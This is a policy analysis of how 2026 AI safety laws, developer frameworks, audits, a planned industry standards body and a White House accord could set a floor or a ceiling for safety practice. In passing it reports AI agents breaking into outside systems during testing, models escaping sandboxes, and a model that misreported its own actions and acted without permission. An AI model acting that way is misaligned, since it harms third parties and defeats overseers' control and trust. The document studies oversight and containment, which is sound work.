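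A larger problem is that the auditor checks the company against a framework the company wrote. A developer that made only a few vague promises could pass easily, just as a polluting chemical plant with a well-documented plan could pass a Responsible Care audit. Outsiders currently have little chance of noticing a broken promise, and the audit should make it harder to break one secretly. But it also makes an ambitious promise riskier, since an auditor may publicly report that the company failed to keep it.

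Illinois made its law stricter than California's in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine rises to $3 million after a first violation. Both states allow a developer to meet some of their requirements by following an equivalent federal rule, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires independent audits. If states keep copying the latest law and adding to it, requirements could rise without any state having a formal process for raising them. Two or three laws are too few to establish a trend, and companies will probably lobby harder as the requirements get more expensive.

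### Whether certification gives legal protection

In September 2026, California passed two more laws about the people who check AI companies. SB 813 is the more important one for the question of floor or ceiling, mainly because of a provision that legislators removed.

Under an early version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury told developers that certification could become a "strategic asset that delivers legal protection".

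Such a rule would have given laggards a strong reason to get certified, but it could also have turned the certificate into a ceiling. Once a company had the presumption, further safeguards would have given it little extra protection in court. Companies might also have looked for the least demanding certifier. The bill let plaintiffs challenge the presumption, but they would have had to find evidence of carelessness inside the company, which is usually difficult.

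The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not contain the presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore cite the audit in its defence, and the court decides how much weight to give it. The audit could hurt the developer's case if the auditor found a problem that the developer then ignored. Under SB 813, failing to comply with a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

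SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria, by January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It doesn't require any company to undergo an audit. The agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, revise its criteria regularly, and state publicly that the criteria do not amount to an endorsement of any AI system. That statement is a reasonable precaution against audits being taken as government approval, although customers may pay more attention to an auditor's logo than to the agency's statement.

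Legislators also removed a promising idea for keeping a floor from becoming a ceiling. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would at one stage have created minimum standards for complying with the law and "advanced safety standards" to recognise systems that substantially exceeded it. A leading company could then have shown customers that it did more than the law required. The signed law has neither set of standards. The software trade group BSA opposed even the later version as premature.

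The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of whether an AI company's controls comply with California law must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not examine their own work, and the people doing an audit may not negotiate for a job with the company during it. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards, which would have been a better safeguard. Every report has to describe what the auditor did not examine, so a company could not honestly present a narrow audit as a complete one. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company, whereas in Illinois it also has to go to the public.

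AB 1405 gives audited companies no legal protection, but it may still affect what they do, because auditors have to follow "widely recognized industry standards" to the extent that suitable ones exist. The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents argued that California was requiring audits before there were comprehensive standards or enough qualified auditors. Legislators moved the start date from 2027 to 2029. If a standards body publishes a suitable standard by then, California's auditors will probably have to use it without another vote by legislators.

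The rules in the EU and California refer to good practice in different words, and the choice of words could matter a great deal.

| Rule | What it refers to | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The forefront of research, beyond best practice | Adopt a framework at that level |
| SB 53 | "Industry-consensus best practices" | Describe how it approaches them |
| AB 1405 | "Widely recognized industry standards" | Nothing directly; its auditor must follow them where they exist |

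All three references change without new legislation, which reduces the danger of lock-in, but they change at different speeds. Research can move ahead of the industry, but a practice becomes part of an industry consensus only after most companies accept it, and it may take years longer to become a widely recognised standard. California's wording therefore tends to follow average practice, while the EU's is at least meant to stay ahead of it.

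### Laggards and leaders

The EU Code should help a laggard more than SB 53 does. It gives a company starting from nothing a list of risks, a sequence of steps and a minimum schedule for its tests. The company can also copy much of METR's example, which METR has placed in the public domain, but it would have to fill in the parts that METR left blank. Some laggards are exempt from the Code's requirements on securing a model's weights, because these don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

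Mistral's case shows how hard it can be for outsiders, including customers, to tell whether the Code has improved a company's safety practice. In December 2025, METR listed Mistral among the companies without a published framework, although Mistral had already signed the Code. This doesn't prove a breach, because Mistral may not have had a model that the safety chapter covered, or it may have sent a framework to the AI Office privately. The Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

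California's approach is almost the reverse. A large developer with weak safety practices has to publish its framework on its website, where everyone can see how little it contains, but it can keep a weak framework indefinitely if it is willing to accept the criticism. A smaller developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, doesn't need a framework. It only has to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, report critical incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

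The two approaches differ more for leaders. The EU's state-of-the-art clause gives them a reason to keep improving and makes it harder to weaken their practices, if the AI Office is prepared to enforce it. Under SB 53, a leader that promises more than its competitors takes on more legal risk and gets nothing from the state in return. Anthropic avoided this in December 2025 by publishing a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go further. The company can still make ambitious promises, but California's rule on frameworks probably does not let the state enforce those that go beyond the compliance framework.

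SB 53 is therefore a floor for honesty more than for safety. It requires companies to disclose what they do and lets California punish them if they do something else, but they are free to do less as long as they say so. The EU Code comes closer to a floor for safety practice, and its state-of-the-art clause is the only provision in any of these laws that could raise the requirements for a framework's content over time. Legislators could combine the two approaches fairly easily by taking the content the EU requires of every framework and adding California's duty to publish the whole framework and Illinois's published audits. They would still have to decide who sets the thresholds, which both approaches leave to the companies.

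## How developers changed their frameworks in 2026

The EU Code and SB 53 left developers free to rewrite most of their frameworks, so 2026 shows fairly well what companies do without a shared standard. Competition weakened some commitments, as supporters of codification would expect, but companies also learned from experience and improved faster than a committee could, as critics would expect. Some companies did both.

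### The texts in January and later in the year

In January 2026, Anthropic was following version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and OpenAI was following the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025.

| | January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on pausing | Promises not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Says it is free to pause, but no longer promises to do so whatever its rivals do |
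| Anthropic on safeguards | Fixed "AI Safety Levels", each with its own measures | Plans for the company, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI on legal duties | Preparedness Framework only | A separate framework for California and the EU, from May |
| OpenAI on training | Safeguards during development for models at "Critical" | Guidelines calling for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, from September |

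Anthropic changed the text of its framework much more often than OpenAI did. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February 24 and July 8, on average 34 days apart. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework to assess Astra in August. But OpenAI announced most of its changes in separate posts. A comparison of only the framework documents, like SaferAI's in 2025, would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's changes.

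Google DeepMind is a less useful test because it added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers before 2026. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, endorsed a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, but that endorsement is not a framework commitment.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May, gives supporters of codification some of their best evidence from the year. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the four risks that the EU Code requires every signatory to assess. OpenAI had dropped persuasion in 2025 and covered it again once the Code required it, though the company could still set the tiers too high to have any effect.

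### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models unless it could keep risks below acceptable levels. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this meant Anthropic would pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24.

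Anthropic justified its change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on all developers, so if one pauses while the others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused can also no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

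The argument depends on rivals not following when one company takes a precaution, but sometimes they do. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. But hosting evaluators is much cheaper than stopping work on a new model, so Altman's promise doesn't show that OpenAI would have matched a long pause.

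Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the difference can be large. At its threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further, far enough that even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model. This would probably require security at roughly level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, which grades defences by how capable an attacker they can stop. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

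A standard that bound Anthropic's rivals could change that. Anthropic has also made some commitments conditional on its competitors, and aims to follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do this through voluntary schemes until governments set up such a system. Anthropic's reason for weakening its own promise is therefore also an argument for codification, provided the standard is strict and covers the relevant developers.

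The February version also added a requirement that Anthropic publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and whether the benefits justify it. This partly answers Collman and colleagues' complaint that developers list risks without estimating the total. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says it will grade itself on but does not consider hard commitments.

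The pledge may also have been weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions even warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself. If he is right, the episode is less of a broken promise, but it also shows how little outsiders can rely on a promise the company can withdraw.

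Five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in its update log that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It later delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said this decision was independent of any safety incidents. The delay came in the same year that Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down, which is a reason not to judge a company's conduct from its framework alone.

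### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) included a clause letting the company adjust its safeguards when a competitor lacks them, before Anthropic made its change. OpenAI kept the clause in 2026. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributed it to growing competitive pressure.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than that competitor guarantees little if the competitor's safeguards are weak. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop 20%. The promise by itself would not prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards until they stopped only 25%. A standard requiring every developer to stop at least 80% would force the rival to improve and also keep OpenAI from dropping below 80%.

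In September, OpenAI did the opposite of what the clause allows by pausing the training and testing of its most capable models without knowing, as InfoCom reports, whether other companies applied comparable standards. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the pause's competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground. An 11-day pause is too short to show much about what OpenAI would do if caution meant losing its lead.

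### What OpenAI changed after the July incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. The NCSC warned that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough, and called for safeguards and real-time oversight from the start of development.

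Developer frameworks had focused on people misusing a finished model, but the July incidents happened during testing, and nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) alone to contain a highly capable model. By November, it was monitoring every internal deployment in which models use tools. It also had its strongest models try to break out of its training systems, to find weaknesses before a model in training did.

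In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called this an aspiration because a more capable model may behave in ways nobody predicted.

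In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how OpenAI's process for approving and monitoring training runs is meant to work. The training team explains how it has trained the model to behave and how it will contain and monitor it. Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. The safety case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI should also be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

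The dissenting report is probably the most useful idea here, and it would be easy to put in a standard. It doesn't depend on any particular test, and an auditor with access to both documents could see whether the training team had answered the criticism or dismissed it. But every person with a veto works for OpenAI and has an interest in new models. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to check the case, but not the power to decide whether training continued. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

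By November 18, seven weeks later, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It accepted that this slowed its releases.

OpenAI had also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview. Neither problem is the kind of dangerous ability that most capability thresholds describe. Altman called the decision normal business, since users would not have liked the model. This fits the pattern in the chemical industry, where Responsible Care seems to have worked best on harms that also cost the companies money.

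### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements to the independent assessments it had promised in September's White House accord.

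Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

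The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as Illinois will require auditors to do. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. Their dispute with OpenAI is a reason to treat this claim with some caution, but the limits they object to are in the published terms.

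The assessors still have much closer access to OpenAI's training than an auditor who only compares documents with a standard. But OpenAI negotiates the scope with each of them and can decline to renew. A standard could set a minimum level of access so that assessors would not have to negotiate it each time.

### The UK institute's statement on best practice

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reached a similar conclusion about the existing frameworks. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, it wrote that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. It was particularly concerned that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. The practices and controls it considers most urgent are meant to address these new challenges.

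The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, rather than impose requirements on them. This order makes sense because developers can try out a practice, and drop it if it fails, before auditors and contracts depend on it. But the institute does not penalize companies that ignore its advice, so the approach does little about laggards in the meantime.

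Informal guidance can also be slow. An international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include Britain and the United States, has existed since 2024 but completed its first document on good evaluation practice only in July 2026 (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). American agencies worked faster on a narrower subject. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May, and by October it and two security agencies had issued ten voluntary practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training or testing. For example, a developer should confirm that it has contained the agents before letting them resume work.

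### What a standard from June 2026 would have contained

To adopt a standard in June 2026 based on the frameworks in place then, a standards body working at ISO's usual pace would have had to start in mid-2023, before any framework existed. A body as fast as the drafters of the EU Code could have started in August 2025.

Such a standard would probably have required capability thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, protection for model weights, safeguards on released models, a named person or committee in charge, and a procedure for updates. Nothing that happened later in the year made these requirements wrong. They would have helped companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but still had no framework.

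It is less clear whether the standard would have included a duty to halt development. Most published frameworks had conditions for halting, but Anthropic had weakened its pledge in February and would presumably have opposed a strict rule in committee. If the body had adopted a standard containing Anthropic's old pledge in January, Anthropic could not have dropped the pledge in February and still conformed. A standard adopted in June might well have codified the weaker version.

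In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a clause that allowed them to weaken their safeguards when a competitor did, so their employees on the committee might easily have agreed to include it in the standard. It was the worst clause the committee could have copied, because the standard would then have given every developer official permission to do the same.

The standard would also have lacked most of what companies adopted or proposed after July.

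| Later practice | Closest equivalent in the frameworks before July's incidents |
|---|---|
| Safety documentation before a frontier training run continues | OpenAI's requirement for safeguards during development, but only at "Critical" |
| No live internet access during frontier training | Protection of model weights, mainly to keep thieves out |
| Automatic pause if nobody answers a priority alert | Anthropic's plan to log and analyse its critical development work |
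| Assessors working inside the company | Outside review of Anthropic's reports |
| Withholding a model that misleads users or exceeds its instructions | Attention to loss of control or something close to it, in five of twelve frameworks |

Anthropic had come closest to anticipating the problem in its July 8 text, which recommends that developers monitor or restrict their models' internal use and limit each model's opportunities for sabotage. A committee that took the best practice on each subject could have included this recommendation, while one that took the median would have left it out. Either way, the committee would have known that parts of its text rested on little agreement, because Ziosi and colleagues had listed the unsolved problems in February.

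### Whether it would have hindered the later changes

The June standard would have allowed all of the later practices. OpenAI could have paused training, cut off internet access, cancelled a release and invited assessors in, and still met every requirement. Nearly all the changes after July were additions, which a company can make to a minimum standard without permission.

Replacing or removing a requirement is harder. In February, Anthropic stopped organising its recommendations around fixed levels because it could not yet specify in advance which tests and safeguards would be right. It asked instead for a strong argument that a model is safe. If a standard had required levels, Anthropic would have had to maintain them for its auditors alongside the new system, or lose its certificate. The levels were rigid, but outsiders could more easily tell whether the company had met them, so people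 could disagree about whether such a requirement would have been bad.

The same danger applies to standards that companies are proposing now. On November 30, OpenAI suggested common thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. If a standard adopted perplexity as its main measure, perplexity could easily remain in audits and contracts after researchers had found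 a better measure, as NIST's composition rule did.

### Whether a minimum discourages companies from doing more

Supporters of codification often respond to the fear that it will become a ceiling by pointing out that a legal minimum forbids no one from doing more. This is true, and OpenAI's actions in 2026 give the argument some support. OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework in May but kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. It added many more precautions after July, when some legal minimums were already in place.

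However, this objection does not address the critics' point, because a standard acts as a ceiling by weakening the incentive to do more than it requires. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A standard that did not require a pause would not have changed that disadvantage, but it could have reduced the benefit of pausing if customers and regulators had accepted a certificate as proof that OpenAI was already careful enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could then have replied that it had followed the recognised standard. No company had that excuse in July, so nobody can tell how much difference it would have made.

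OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to do more. The incidents were public and embarrassing, governments were asking questions, and in November California sued the company over the incidents. Such pressure can push practice above a minimum for a while, but it may fade, and OpenAI could drop its new guidelines as freely as it adopted them. A standard can keep the improvements in place after the pressure fades.

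To do that, the standard's maintainers would have to act soon after an incident. OpenAI published its training guidelines less than three months after the July break-in. A standard revised only each April, like recent versions of Cyber Essentials, would not have required anything similar until nine months after the break-in. A serious incident should therefore trigger its own review, with the power to issue interim requirements that expire unless the committee confirms them.

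## The White House accord and the planned industry standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American standards body to test the most capable AI models before release. He wanted it running by the end of the year. In September, the White House and six companies instead signed a voluntary accord, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked on a standards body of their own.

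The accord followed a dispute in June. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their launch, after researchers at Amazon bypassed one of Fable's safeguards. According to TechCentral, Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide and needed about two weeks to negotiate their return, in talks that it said had no rules or protocol. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Developers therefore had a commercial reason to want a predictable procedure, whatever they thought about safety.

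### Hassabis's standards body and Amodei's agency

Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The industry pays for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that an AI equivalent should set benchmarks to decide which models count as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Independent members would hold most of the board's seats, according to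 Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The plan guards against lock-in better than NIST's password guideline did. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and retire any that had become too easy. It would eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also tighten its requirements as the danger grew, and even coordinate a slowdown. But Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the tests had proved reliable, or what would trigger stricter rules. A review shortly before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents.

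He expects companies to value the title "Frontier Lab" and told Axios that it would be a "prestige kind of asset". A company would earn the title for having powerful models, but customers could easily take it as a sign that the models are safe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. He compares AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed badly. Anthropic (2026) worked out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. Developers would test their models for four kinds of risk and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the company's risk report. If the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, the agency could fine the company or stop it from deploying further models.

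One option in Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on a list of specific violations, not on its own view of the risk. Evaluators' findings would then matter a great deal, and companies would have a strong reason to hire lenient evaluators, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

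Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Hassabis and Amodei, along with Sam Altman, want outside testing before release and a body that can limit access to models it considers too dangerous. Hassabis and Amodei differ mainly over who should have the final authority. Hassabis's first stage was easier to reconcile with government policy, because President Trump had signed an order in June asking companies to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. According to KIOS's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Amodei's agency and Hassabis's second stage would therefore both need Congress to act.

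### What is known about the planned body

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) gives no details from OpenAI about the body's rules or powers.

The other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body at the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its provisional name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying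 outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce them.

The companies had reportedly wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. This is plausible because Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering a Finra-like watchdog. The companies do not appear to have announced the standards body's launch by 4 December, so its name, its rules and even the absence of government oversight could still change.

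### What FINRA has that the planned body would lack

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) describes the legal powers that make FINRA more than a trade association. The table compares those powers with what is known of the AI companies' plan.

| | FINRA | Planned AI body, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | No legal power to compel it |
| Rules | Bind members with the force of law | Bind only companies that agree to them |
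| Supervision | The SEC can add, change or delete rules | None by government |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | Not reported |
| Disputes | Appeal to the SEC, then to a federal court | Not reported |

An AI company that disliked one of the planned body's rules could leave and continue selling its models, whereas a broker has to obey FINRA's rules or leave the business. The companies with the worst safety practices could also decline to join, so the body might do little about them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that sees some appeal in the FINRA model, also stresses that the SEC supplied a "public backstop".

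Thomas argues that an unsupervised self-regulator does best by writing one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stopping, a problem central to the dispute over floors and ceilings. To prevent this, he would give a government supervisor, which the planned body lacks, the power to request a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date and to write the rule if the industry's response was inadequate. Companies would then have a reason to keep improving the standard, because they would rather write the rules themselves.

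Antitrust law is another difficulty, because an agreement among rivals to slow down development goes well beyond ordinary standard-setting. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination. Until it does, a private body would struggle to use the strictest measure in Hassabis's plan. Thomas suggests the president could meanwhile sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would exempt the companies from antitrust liability. The government could also refuse to buy AI from companies that did not follow the body's standards. That would give the body some of the influence that Cyber Essentials gained from government contracts, though a developer with few federal customers could ignore the standards.

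Industry funding would create a further conflict of interest. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses the conflict by giving public governors a majority, but people still worry that those governors' interests shift over time. Nguyen and colleagues would go further by using only money from outside the industry to define what "safe" means. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would run the tests. The companies' funding would also be tied to several years of guaranteed access to their models, including those used only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or its access.

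They also advise the body to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a particular model on a particular benchmark, because measurement science is too immature and models change too quickly. The body should also admit that its early findings are provisional. This would reduce the danger of lock-in, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that certifying processes may not change results much.

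FINRA also has critics. A 2025 article in the Washington Examiner called such bodies "an administrative state inside the administrative state" because they exercise government powers without proper accountability. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that the model might still suit AI, which moves faster than federal rulemaking. Neither Hassabis nor Thomas offers evidence that FINRA has reduced misconduct among brokers. They base their case on its structure, and a copy without the SEC would lack the most important part of that structure.

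### The four layers of the accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance.

The accord describes four layers of checks. The milestones in the table come from a White House statement after a meeting with the companies on 3 December, which Reuters reported in The Standard.

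| Layer | What it is for | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls and monitoring work | Hire one by 31 December |
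| Board committee | Review the reports of the team and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes the problems | Aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance |

Banks and other regulated businesses use much the same arrangement. Its strength is that a problem can reach someone able to act on it by several routes. If a monitoring system misses an agent that has reached an outside network, the internal team may notice the gap, and if managers ignore the team, the auditor or the board committee may still intervene. The accord also covers training and specifically mentions models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, so, unlike Hassabis's review before release, it addresses the kind of incident that happened in July.

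The accord does not specify what qualifications auditors need, which methods they should use or how independent of the company they must be. A company can choose and pay its own auditor, as in the card industry. It does not have to publish the report, so an auditor could find a serious fault without anyone else outside the company learning of it. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not require the company to stop a training run or a release while it does so.

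### What companies can write in eight weeks

The White House did not say who would write the standards due by 31 January. It called them "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which suggests that each company will write its own. The accord also has the companies meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they could agree on a common text. Either way, no outside body or agency has to approve the result. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI may be too new to write the standards by then, given its reported schedule.

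The companies had 59 days between the December meeting and the deadline, while the EU Code took about ten months to write. With so little time, a company will mostly write down what it already does. OpenAI could use its November rules on internet access, monitoring and safety reviews. NVIDIA, whose framework had no capability thresholds in December 2025, would have less to draw on. A common text would probably contain even less, since all six companies would have to agree on it.

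A short deadline is a bigger problem for some requirements than for others. A company can form a team and a board committee in a few weeks because it knows how to do both. It could also adopt a rule that someone must monitor every internal agent that uses tools. But companies are unlikely to agree by the end of January on what share of attempted break-outs the monitor must detect. They would first need a shared test with realistic attempts, and then some reason to think that 95% was enough and 80% was not.

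The order of the deadlines is also odd. Companies must hire an auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may have nothing definite to check at first. The auditor could help write the standards, but would then be checking its own work. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so its first meeting may consist largely of approving documents.

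Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The milestones are still better than no dates, because a journalist can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor. Outsiders will find it much harder to learn what the auditor is allowed to see. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors may meet the deadline even though none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

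### The case for the accord and the case against

Supporters value the accord's flexibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. Companies can replace a monitoring method as soon as they find a better one, without waiting for a committee or Congress.

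Although the accord is voluntary, it may also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so when companies broke public promises about privacy and security. If an AI company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the commission could take it to court. The White House task force that meets with the signatories plans a committee to coordinate with the commission and the Justice Department, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

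This kind of enforcement works only for definite promises. The commission can test a promise to stop a model within 35 seconds, but a company can defend almost any controls as "robust". This gives companies a reason to keep their standards vague, as SB 53 does. The commission may also be reluctant to act. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and Trump has rejected calls for more AI regulation.

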